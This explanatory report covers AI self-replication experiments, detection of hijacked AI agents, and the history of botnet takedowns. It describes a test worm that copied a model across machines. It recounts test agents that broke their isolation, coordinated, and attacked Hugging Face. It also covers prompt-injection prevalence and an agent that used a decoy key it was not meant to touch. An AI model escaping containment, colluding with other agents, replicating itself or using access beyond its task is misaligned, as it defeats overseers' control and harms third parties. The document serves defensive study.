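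In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether cheap devices could run an AI model. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they divided it among all 15. Together, the boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens a second. A 100-word email would take nearly six minutes, and a task requiring 10,000 tokens of output would take about seven hours.

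In a second experiment, a small model with 9 billion parameters installed another model on eight of nine types of unfamiliar machine. In some tests, small models could leave notes for later copies of themselves, and their success rate at this task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

The third experiment combined these steps on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. The researchers started a worm on one machine with instructions to reach the others, copy itself and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, which is much larger than the models meant for household devices, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole task. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report.

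The model being installed had only 8 billion parameters, according to the same report. GLM-5.2 was therefore directing the spread of a much smaller model, and had not shown that it could fit itself onto a TV box. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

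Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, thought the headline claimed too much. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and thought it had still fallen short (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

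Zhou and Freeman had themselves described the results as an upper bound because of the missing password. But Kimwolf spread through real TV boxes with much the same weakness, so that condition is less artificial than it sounds. Kurtzer's other objections are harder to answer. A worm inside a firewalled test network does not have to get past home routers, compete with other malware or deal with annoyed owners.

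Kimwolf's two million TV boxes, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. At the measured speed, those copies would together produce about 52,000 tokens a second. 华尔街见闻 gives a higher figure, 80,000, which it equates to 40 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. By either estimate, one of the largest botnets on record would supply about as much computing as a small rented cluster. The real figure would probably be lower still, because the 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network, and few homes have that many.

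Smaller models run much faster, but they are less capable. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on a single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, which was already controlling part of his house. The model generated about 13 tokens a second, and the computer's normal work continued. But when he asked it to switch on a light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it produced the command anyway. A version four times the size needed more memory than the computer had to spare. An attacker would face a similar choice between a model small enough to run unnoticed and one capable enough to do the job.

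Zhou and Freeman expect the choice to become easier. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and small models that can replicate may follow soon after. Earlier results make rapid progress plausible. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models on 86 tasks related to self-replication. They found no credible threat yet, although the models succeeded at many parts of self-replication. In Palisade's tests, frontier models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Extending that trend to small models is still a guess, particularly since they have to combine many steps without an error.

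Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of devices infected by such a worm would double every few days, whereas Mirai's doubled every 75 minutes at first. They think the worm would still be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to attack. It could also work out how to use devices that its creator had never seen. But for a criminal who only wants to send traffic from TV boxes, Kimwolf's ordinary malware is faster and needs no model.

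### Amodei's warning

A month before those experiments appeared, Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For comparison, the White House put the damage from the 2017 malware NotPetya at about $10 billion.

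Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down AI development, and both are relevant to the forecast. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The incident began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, Franzen reports. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some risked their test scores on experiments that might help the group. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared what a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities would do.

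Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Lee objected that controlling a swarm that large would need a great deal of computing. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and said Amodei had not shown how the concept would become reality.

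Other specialists were closer to Amodei's view. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said a swarm would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti thought thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions very quickly could cause meaningful disruption. Neither argument requires the entire internet to fall, which is the part of the warning that is hardest to defend.

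The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence because OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, so they were less restrained than a public product would be. But the agents depended on a model that OpenAI controlled, and they still broke out and attacked another company. Being able to switch off a model is of limited use if nobody realises in time that the provider should do so. The incident supports Amodei's concern about control much better than it supports his timetable, which runs until September 2027.

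Amodei was writing about runaway agents, and most of his critics discussed swarms that attackers would run. Neither the runaway agents nor the swarms would need access to anybody's personal assistant. A criminal who hijacks assistants for fraud needs much less computing and can leave the owners to pay for it, so Lee's argument is weaker for this kind of fraud. Misusing a mailbox that an assistant can already access also takes far less skill than breaking into computers across the internet. Fraud with hijacked assistants could therefore become common even if Notch is right about the swarm.

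## How hijacked devices and agents can be detected

Defenders usually find a botnet through the traffic its machines send. A bot may search for new victims, look up its operator's server, report to it or attack someone, any of which can leave records outside the victim's home. A hijacked agent may do none of these things. It can connect to its owner's email provider, as it does every day, and send a message the owner never asked for. The companies that run the model and hold the account have a better chance of noticing, but they would have to find a few hijacked agents among millions that haven't been hijacked.

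### Honeypots and unused addresses

A honeypot is a decoy system that few people have an honest reason to contact, so almost every visit is suspicious. Researchers can collect the malware that visitors leave, run it on an isolated computer and see which servers it contacts. This shows how the botnet works, but usually not how big it is, because bots that report to a central server seldom contact one another.

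A network telescope, which monitors unused internet addresses, applies the same idea on a larger scale. The one that recorded Mirai's growth could detect hundreds of thousands of bots because they searched for victims at random addresses. It would have detected much less of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details, because Torpig infected computers when people visited ordinary websites that criminals had altered.

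Honeypots still catch people who hunt for exposed agents and models, and Poireault reports that Symantec's honeypots have done so. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) dates the first honeypots designed for AI attackers to late 2024. Some of these contain text that manipulates an attacking agent into revealing itself, but newer models increasingly resist such text, and researchers have built attack agents that skip suspected honeypots.

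A hijacked assistant is unlikely to visit a honeypot or an unused address, because the attacker can already target its owner's contacts. A decoy has to be somewhere the attacker will look, such as the owner's mailbox.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that sets off an alarm when it leaks or someone tries it. Decoy credentials predate AI agents, and *PHANTOM* (2026) describes Canarytokens, an online service that supplies them.

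In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026), decoy keys were placed in the text an agent was working with, and a monitor checked the agent's output for them. The monitor caught every leak in a small set of test scenarios without a false alarm, though Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary. They also give a rule for choosing the number of decoys. If the text contains *m* real keys and *k* decoys, an attacker who takes one at random has a *k*/(*m* + *k*) chance of taking a decoy, which is 75% with one real key and three decoys. This protection can fail if the text shows which key works.

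Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested what decoys add to ordinary security. An AI attacker tried to steal records from a mock service through a flaw that exposed a key. It succeeded in all 20 sessions when the flaw was open and in none of 20 when it was closed. In another 20 sessions, the service offered a decoy key in place of the real one. The attacker stole nothing, and the service identified it and cut it off in 19 of those sessions. Closing the flaw was enough to prevent theft, but the decoy also helped the service identify the attacker.

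In a separate test, a legitimate agent that already held the correct key found the decoy, used it and lost its access. Decoys are based on the assumption that honest users leave them alone, but an agent trying to finish a task may not. This was a single run with a small model, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would do this elsewhere. Still, it is a good reason to make the response to such an alarm reversible. Ghifiardi's system blocked the agent for only 15 minutes.

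### Name lookups and traffic patterns

A bot that contacts a server by its domain name first has to look up the server's address. The internet provider or company that answers the lookup can compare the name with a list of domains that criminals use. Infoblox found signs of Kimwolf on its customers' networks this way. Domain names that a bot computes can stand out even if they are on no list, because an infected computer keeps looking up strange names that mostly do not exist. Lookups are less useful for counting infected machines, because many machines in an office may share one name server. An outsider may then learn that the office has an infected machine but not how many.

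The timing and volume of network traffic can reveal an infection even when the traffic is encrypted. Torpig's bots, for example, contacted their server every 20 minutes.

Signals like these worked well against the servers running OpenClaw that DataDome saw copying prices from travel and retail sites. Whoever controlled the servers, they were doing ordinary bot work and looked like ordinary bots. Many of their addresses were already in databases of known threats, and their browsers reported combinations of features that a real device would be unlikely to have. Only 10% of sessions attempted the JavaScript tests that websites use to check a visitor's browser.

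Network traffic reveals much less about a hijacked assistant that sends a false invoice than about a hijacked device. The assistant looks up the mail company's domain, as it does when sending legitimate mail. The connection is encrypted, the access token is valid, and the owner has allowed the agent to send mail. If the agent runs on a company's servers, its traffic may never cross the owner's home network. Regular timing isn't suspicious either, since an assistant working normally may check for new mail every 20 minutes. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) mentions research in which different agent applications left distinct patterns in network traffic. These patterns can identify the application, but a hijacked copy may well produce the same pattern as a normal one.

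Network monitoring can still help detect a hijack that depends on an outside server. The financial-adviser skill on ClawHub repeatedly fetched its product list from one website, so lookups of that domain would have pointed to the affected agents. The infostealers that copy agents' keys also have to send them out over the network, where monitoring may detect the traffic.

### Sinkholes and the size of Torpig

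Bots contact a sinkhole on their own, so defenders do not have to search for them. In 2009, researchers registered domain names that the Torpig botnet would later use, and they received reports from the whole botnet for ten days.

Torpig was unusually easy to count accurately because each bot sent an identifier, calculated mainly from the computer's hard disk, that stayed the same when the computer's internet address changed. In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues combined this identifier with other details, such as the version of Windows, and counted 182,800 bots after subtracting 114 machines that seemed to belong to researchers or other curious visitors. In the same ten days, 1,247,642 internet addresses contacted their server, so counting addresses would have given a total almost seven times as large.

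The error varied by country, because some internet providers changed their customers' addresses far more often than others:

| Country | Internet addresses | Bots | Addresses per bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.8 |

Counting infections by IP address made Germany appear to have twice as many as the United States, when it had fewer than half as many. One computer used 694 addresses in ten days. Counting addresses can also underestimate infections, because computers in a home or office often share a single public address. Stone-Gross and colleagues found 9,336 bots behind 2,753 shared addresses.

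Counting addresses over a shorter period removes most of the error. Within any one hour, the number of addresses differed from the number of bots by only about 1%, because few computers changed address in that time. This supports the hourly method that other researchers later used for Mirai. However, an hourly count measures how many bots are online at once. For Torpig that was typically about 49,000, compared with 182,800 in total, and both are reasonable measures of its size.

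Defenders could count hijacked agents with a sinkhole only if the agents contacted a server that the defenders could take over. This would work for a skill that fetches its instructions from a website, but not for stolen tokens, because a thief can use them without a control server.

Internet addresses would be an even less reliable way to count agents than to count computers. Thousands of agents hosted by one company might share a few addresses, while an assistant on a laptop might use several in a day. Account numbers would be more reliable, and model providers and mail companies already have them, but one person may own many accounts, as on Moltbook.

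### What the model provider can see

A model provider receives the text that all its customers' agents read and the actions that the model requests. If an attacker shows the same text to a million agents, each owner would see only one odd message, but the provider could see the text appear in many unrelated accounts, followed each time by the same unexpected action.

Injected text on the public web is repetitive. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for nearly 4,000 suspicious phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses and in results from two internet-scanning services. They confirmed about 15,400 injected instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. A provider could therefore detect most of the known examples by recognising those templates.

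Matching phrases is not enough, however, because about half of the 31,206 initial matches were innocent, such as tutorials about prompt injection. Many of the confirmed instructions were also not attempts to take over an agent. Some website owners wanted to keep AI systems from using their content, and others wanted to expose automated visitors. In tests on 13 models, compliance with the instructions reached 8% for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and was 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its original structure.

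Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search with similar results. Most initial matches were harmless, and the malicious examples were mostly crude pranks or experiments. The number of malicious examples rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google does not give the counts. Both searches covered mainly public web pages, so they would have missed an instruction in a private email or a shared document.

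Attackers can also change their wording. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that a company cannot solve this problem once and move on. The provider cannot see what an attacker does with copied tokens outside its model, and it may not share the patterns it does find. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that individual customers cannot see patterns across a vendor's other customers, and that the vendor has no obligation to disclose them.

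### What the account company can see

A mail, storage or social media company sees an account's activity whether the orders come from the owner, the agent or a thief with a copied token. It can notice a token being used from a new place, or many accounts suddenly behaving alike. Egele and colleagues used the second sign to find hijacked Twitter accounts.

A careful thief can weaken both signals. Malware such as GhostSocks lets the thief connect through the victim's own computer, and fraud that uses one mailbox does not produce a group of similar accounts. In another post from April 2026, Google says that companies have tried to recognise stolen browser sessions by their behaviour, but that persistent attackers could often get around these checks.

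Websites may find it easier to recognise agents in general. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded how seven browsing agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and used a forum on a test website. Some agents pasted text where a person would type, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

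The classifier separates agents from people, but it may not separate hijacked agents from normal ones, because a hijacked agent probably clicks much as it did before. Identity schemes have the same limitation. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests so that a website can verify who runs it, but participation is voluntary, and a hijacked agent that takes part would still produce valid signatures.

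The victim of a fraud and the model provider may each hold part of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI separately noticed a problem in its own test. Nobody could say whose agents were responsible until the two investigations connected.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace a suspicious agent to the account behind it. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive marker, such as an invented reference number, into something the agent will read. The model's provider then searches a short period of its logs for the marker and finds the account. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the agent's operator was not trying to avoid it. Somebody still has to work out whether the account's owner is a criminal or a victim, and the method does not work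 for an agent whose model runs on its operator's own computers.

### What skill registries and owners can see

A registry such as ClawHub can inspect a skill before any agent installs it, but automated scanners often disagree about which skills are dangerous. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702 (38%). Two security specialists reviewed a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner found about 61% of the skills that the specialists thought needed attention, and the worst found about 22%. The specialists flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so not all of the missed skills were malicious.

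Part of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), VirusTotal, which mainly recognises known malware, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and permissions, flagged only 14 of those 206, but it flagged three quarters of the skills that ClawHub rated suspicious. ClawHub's ratings come from a language model, so they are not a reliable standard for judging either scanner, but a registry that used only one scanner would miss a lot.

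Other users provide little additional checking. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had no stars and no comments.

The owner is best placed to know whether a message was wanted, but needs a record of what the agent read, which tools it used and what it changed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends logs that nobody can alter undetected, stored away from the machine where the agent runs. Otherwise an attacker who controls the agent might be able to edit them.

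Few people will read such a log every day, so a short weekly list of new recipients, payment details and skills would be more realistic. An owner might well spot an unfamiliar bank account among five items, but probably not among 5,000.

### The problem of false alarms

Suppose attackers have hijacked 10,000 of 10 million agents. A detector catches 99% of the hijacked agents and raises a false alarm for 1% of the innocent ones. It correctly flags 9,900 agents, but it also flags 99,900 of the 9,990,000 innocent ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right.

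If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, the detector flags only 999 innocent agents, and about 91% of its alarms are correct. When hijacked agents are rare, reducing false alarms can matter far more than catching the last few of them.

Current detectors can be much worse than the first example. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several that examine the record of an agent's actions after a session has ended. One gave a hijacked session a higher risk score than an innocent one 88% of the time, which sounds respectable. At its chosen setting, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions but also flagged 19% of the others. The last row of this table applies those rates to the 10 million agents:

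| Detector | Hijacked agents flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, 1% false alarms | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Catches 99%, 0.01% false alarms | 9,900 | 999 | 91% |
| Catches 77%, 19% false alarms | 7,710 | About 1.9 million | 0.4% |

Published evaluations can hide this problem. Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. With so many attacks, many of a detector's alarms will be correct even if it often flags normal activity.

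Another detector in the same study read the full text of each session. It caught 76% of hijacked sessions with no false alarms on the data it had been trained for, but did no better than chance on a second data set. It had apparently learned quirks of how the first set was made. For example, the number "2026" appeared in most of the innocent sessions and very few of the hijacked ones.

A monitor that used a language model to check whether each action served the user's request worked better on unfamiliar data. In its best result, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of innocent ones. If one agent in a thousand were hijacked, about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

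A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose another detector, also with a 99% catch rate and 1% false alarms, examines only the agents that the first one flagged. If the two make unrelated mistakes, 9,801 hijacked agents and 999 innocent ones remain, and again about 91% of the alarms are right. Their mistakes may overlap, though, because an unusual but honest request can trigger both. The best second check would probably use different evidence. For example, a model provider could flag a strange instruction, and the mail company could then check whether the account had started sending mail to new people.

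### The privacy objection

To recognise a false invoice, someone has to examine what agents read and write. That may include medical results, love letters and messages from people who never agreed to let an AI system see them. False alarms make the intrusion worse. In the first example, people reviewing every alarm would look into the affairs of 99,900 owners whose agents had not been hijacked to find 9,900 agents that had. A company or government could also use the detection system to search for things other than hijackings.

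An automatic check that keeps nothing can fairly be defended on the grounds that the model provider already has to process the text, so the check exposes it to nobody new. This defense is much weaker if the provider stores the text for longer or lets employees read it.

Detectors can also work without reading the text. Abbasi and colleagues tested some that used little more than which tools an agent called, in what order, and how long the results were. The best caught 68% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the others. That is too many false alarms to rely on it alone, but it could help select sessions for closer inspection. It would need regular retraining because owners often add new tools, and its false alarms rose steeply when agents used tools that were not in its training data.

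Chocron and colleagues' method is narrower still, since the provider searches only for a particular marker in a short period. They want providers to accept requests only from authorised investigators, limit the number of requests and record each one. But the method requires providers to store customers' sessions for some time, because they can search only what they have kept.

Botnet researchers have faced a version of this problem. Torpig's bots sent Stone-Gross and colleagues about 70 gigabytes of stolen data, including login details for 8,310 accounts at financial institutions. The researchers aimed to minimize harm and to collect enough information to notify the victims. They removed each file from their internet-facing server after downloading it, so an intruder would not find the older data.

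Those rules are a useful model for handling data after a hijacking, but they don't justify monitoring everyone, because most owners of AI agents have lost nothing, whereas criminals had already stolen the Torpig victims' data. Keeping logs under the owner's control avoids much of the problem, and an owner who suspects a hijacking could choose to share the relevant part. But a provider could no longer compare activity across accounts, which may be the only way to notice an attack that looks harmless in each mailbox.

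## How botnets were taken down, and whether they stayed down

Defenders who find a botnet can try to cut it off from its operator. Some takedowns have lasted for years, while others have failed within weeks. The result depends largely on whether defenders block all of the operator's routes to the bots and whether the operator remains free to build another botnet.

### The steps of a takedown

Investigators start by mapping the control system, including any backup addresses in the malware's code. This can take months. Akamai began monitoring the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets with officials and other companies in late 2025, and the seizures came in March 2026.

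A botnet can survive a takedown that misses a single backup server. Suppose its main server is in Texas, and its bots try a server in Germany whenever the first one doesn't answer. If American police seize the Texas server on a Monday, the bots will contact the German one the same day, and the operator can use it to send them a third address. By the time German police have a warrant, the bots no longer need the German server.

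The next step is to get legal authority. In the United States, a search warrant lets investigators copy a server's records, and a seizure warrant lets them take control of a server or domain name. Prosecutors can also ask a civil court for an injunction, an order to stop a continuing crime, which may include instructions for domain companies and internet providers. Private companies have used civil courts too, as in 2010, when Microsoft obtained an order that cut off 277 domain names belonging to the Waledac spam botnet. Since December 2016, a federal rule has also let a single judge authorise remote searches of a botnet's infected computers if those computers are in five or more court districts.

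Investigators then try to seize all the servers and domains at once and point the domains at a sinkhole. Ideally, police search the suspects' homes at the same time, before anyone can wipe a computer or set up a new server.

### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows PCs from late 2008, tried to reach its operators at domain names that it computed. Its first two versions together generated 500 names a day under eight endings, such as .com and .org. Researchers began buying the names before the operators could. CircleID (2009) reports that continuing to buy them would have cost thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future, so in January 2009 security and domain companies formed what became the Conficker Working Group.

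The group's most important members were registries, the organisations that keep the master list of domain names under each ending. A registry can block or reserve a name without anyone having to buy it. Zeigast describes in *Conficker Sinkhole* how the group directed names to its own server. When infected computers contacted that server, the defenders could see which internet addresses had machines that needed cleaning.

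On March 4, 2009, investigators found a version of Conficker that would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, starting on April 1, four weeks later. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) recounts that staff at ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, began contacting every registry that ran one of those endings. Many of the endings belonged to individual countries, whose registries had no obligation to help an informal group of companies and volunteers.

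Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so an operator who obtained one unblocked name could have reached about 1% of the computers that day and sent them new software. The registries therefore had to block almost all the names every day. Zeigast's slides report only "some success" against this version.

The new version could also pass files directly from one infected computer to another. In April the operators used this route to install another version on some machines. In its own review, summarised in Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*, the working group called keeping the botnet out of its creator's control its biggest achievement. That is slightly generous, since the operators still reached some machines in April, but they never put most of the botnet to use.

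Registries blocked Conficker's domain names largely by voluntary agreement, and ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* stresses the role of trust between domain companies and security researchers. But the blocking had to continue as long as infected computers kept generating new names. Members of the group later said they should have put more effort into cleanup from the start, although some doubted that anyone could have cleaned every machine.

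### Coreflood

By April 2011, Coreflood had been stealing bank passwords for nearly a decade and had infected more than two million computers. That month, the US Justice Department filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed people, seized five control servers and took over 29 domain names.

A sinkhole normally sends bots no commands, but in this case a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the control server with one that did. A nonprofit organisation ran the substitute server, which sent a stop command to the malware whenever an infected computer in the United States made contact. The malware stayed on the disk and started again each time the computer restarted, but it then contacted the substitute server and received the same command.

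Officials wanted the malware to stop because Coreflood's operators had kept releasing new versions that antivirus programs did not yet recognise. Stopping it gave antivirus companies time to catch up. Within about ten days, daily contacts from American computers fell from nearly 800,000 to fewer than 100,000. The drop overstates how many owners had cleaned their computers, because a stopped bot makes no contact until the computer restarts.

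The government promised not to look at anything stored on the computers. Chris Palmer, then technology director of EFF, still called the plan "extremely sketchy" because nobody could be sure what a command would do on millions of other people's machines. No serious damage came to light. But Coreflood already contained a stop command that officials could test beforehand, an advantage that would be hard to count on again.

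### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus was much harder to seize because it was peer-to-peer and used algorithmically generated domain names as a backup. According to the FBI, it had infected 500,000 to a million computers and been used to steal more than $100 million. Earlier attempts to break the network had failed, partly because the operators could repair it faster than researchers could take it apart.

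In late May 2014, police and researchers from several countries attacked both routes at the same time. The researchers filled the bots' peer lists with addresses that the defenders controlled. A federal court in Pittsburgh ordered American registries to redirect the backup domain names to a government server. Some backup names ended in .ru, which Russia controls, so the court ordered American internet providers to block their customers from reaching those names.

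Six weeks later, the Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all of the active bots were no longer under the operators' control, and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%. By then, researchers had found a new version of the malware in spam. It had dropped the peer-to-peer network and relied on computed domain names. Whoever released it had to infect computers from scratch because they still couldn't control the old bots.

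The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, remained in Russia despite American criminal charges and a $3 million reward. The defenders had broken the botnet without Russia's help, but they could not prevent him from starting again.

### Emotet

Emotet began as malware that stole bank details and grew into a service that installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware, on computers it had already infected. American prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That month, authorities from eight countries seized control of several hundred Emotet servers.

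German federal police then used Emotet's own update system to send the bots a new version that contacted only police servers and was set to remove itself on April 25, 2021. After that date, there should have been little of the botnet left to control, whereas Conficker's defenders had to keep blocking domain names for years.

Emotet came back in November 2021, less than ten months after the seizure. The operators of TrickBot, another botnet, installed a new version of Emotet on computers they already controlled. The two groups had long done business together, and Emotet had often installed TrickBot. Lumen counted about 130,000 new Emotet bots by March 2022. The old bots had not returned, so the removal had worked. But the people behind Emotet still knew how to build it, and they had a business partner that controlled other infected computers.

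### Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad

In December 2025, a Lumen employee noticed Kimwolf's servers communicating with a machine that Lumen itself hosted. The machine turned out to be one of the botnet's main control servers. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Peterson, 2026) describes how this tip led to a search warrant and then to the server's source code, attack logs and login records. Peterson, a US Defense Department investigator, had led the FBI's case against Mirai's creators. Organisations he contacted confirmed that they had been attacked at the times in the logs.

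The login records helped identify a suspect. The server's administrator had connected through services that hide a user's real address. Peterson found that some of the same addresses had been used to log in to chat accounts where someone discussed running Kimwolf. Someone had also logged in to those accounts from a home in Ottawa.

On March 19, 2026, American investigators seized the infrastructure of all four botnets while Canadian police searched the Ottawa home and German police carried out their own operation. The U.S. Department of Justice thanked 20 companies and organisations for their help, including cloud hosts, a payment company and the Registrar of Last Resort, which takes charge of domain names that criminals have used.

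Canadian police did not arrest the suspect, a 23-year-old man, until May 20. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that he faces charges in Canada and the United States, where the maximum sentence is ten years. He had earlier denied any involvement. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that he has since been extradited.

Security experts told Peterson that in the two months between the search and the arrest, Kimwolf was running again and launching attacks of several terabits per second, compared with about 30 before the seizures. It now received its orders through Tor, a network that hides where a server is. Peterson also cites a draft email, allegedly by the suspect, which mocked the investigation and claimed that the botnet had 36.6 million devices, but nothing supports that number.

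### What happened after March 2026

A version of Kimwolf designed to survive takedowns was in use before the seizures. CyberScoop, citing Unit 42, dates it to February. Its bots look up their server's address in an Ethereum directory, which domain companies don't control. They try five public services in random order and use Tor if all five fail. It is unclear whether Kimwolf's original operators made this version or someone else borrowed the code and the name.

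The largest attacks became more common just after the seizures, then declined. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of the year and 805 in the second, about six times as many. In its next report, Cloudflare counted 251 in the third quarter and suggested that the police action may be the reason for the drop.

The timing makes that explanation doubtful. If seizing the servers in March had stopped the attacks, the drop should have begun in April. Other attackers may have caused the spring increase. Cloudflare saw a shift towards reflection, in which an attacker sends forged requests to ordinary servers, which then send much larger replies to the target. This method needs far fewer hijacked devices. The arrest in May and a separate crackdown on denial-of-service-for-hire sites in April may also have contributed to the later drop. The quarterly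 totals don't show how much each of these causes contributed, and even the third-quarter total was nearly twice the first-quarter total.

Meanwhile, other botnets have begun doing the same work. Cloudflare names Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot as new variants, and the traffic it counted from botnets related to Mirai peaked at 57 petabytes in August. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* that Evooo1Bot uses Mirai's code but turns routers and similar devices into lasting proxies.

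A botnet that stopped attacking and only rented out proxies would not show up in attack counts. Kimwolf may have been moving toward this model. In January 2026, someone using a chat account that Peterson attributes to the suspect proposed removing the attack functions, because every attack overloaded the devices and spoiled the proxy service. Attacks could therefore fall because an operator has found a better business, while just as many households remain infected.

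Older botnets have also survived official action. American authorities disrupted Moobot, a botnet of infected routers, under a court order in 2024. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, August 2026) describes an exposed server that held Moobot's source code and records of current attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Google and other companies dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes on November 2. The boxes came with the malicious software already installed, so their owners still have it.

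### Research on how long takedowns last

The best measurements concern booters, websites where customers pay a few dollars a month to launch denial-of-service attacks. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two waves of closures. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023, authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had returned after losing domains in the first wave.

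Some of the researchers worked with the police and hosted the page shown on the seized sites, so they could count visitors. They also tracked new domains that the booters announced on Telegram. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. After the second wave, all 11 came back, typically within two days. Most had registered a similar domain name with a different ending.

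The operators who returned did not recover their earlier business. Their new domains attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Some operators left the market, and a few tried to sell their source code.

Vu and colleagues compared four sources over two years to see whether attacks fell. Two were networks of honeypots that imitate the servers attackers use for reflection. The third was Netscout's record of attacks on its customers, and the fourth was the running attack totals that many booters publish to impress buyers.

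| Source | Weekly attacks before the first wave | Weekly attacks just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | About 45,000 | About 25,000 |
| AmpPot honeypots | About 80,000 | About 40,000 |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters mostly sell | About 100,000 | About 70,000 |
| Booters' own totals | About 55 million | About 45 million |

The researchers used a statistical model to allow for long-term trends and the time of year, and found a significant fall in all four sources. The fall lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the sources.

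Even six weeks may overstate the effect, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. Two of the four sources also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no such takedown. A short break can still be useful at the right time, and police often choose December for these operations because teenagers with new games and free time tend to attack one another then.

An earlier round of closures had much the same result. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter sites. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looked like, then examined five months of traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers. They found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) that the seizure reduced booter traffic only temporarily. One of the sites soon reopened under a new domain name.

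Booter takedowns are an imperfect guide to botnet takedowns. Many booters use reflection and rented servers, so an operator who loses a domain keeps everything else, including a Telegram channel with customers. An operator who loses a botnet's control servers may also lose the bots, as happened with GameOver Zeus. Botnet takedowns could therefore last longer if defenders find every backup, but Kimwolf's return suggests that this is becoming harder.

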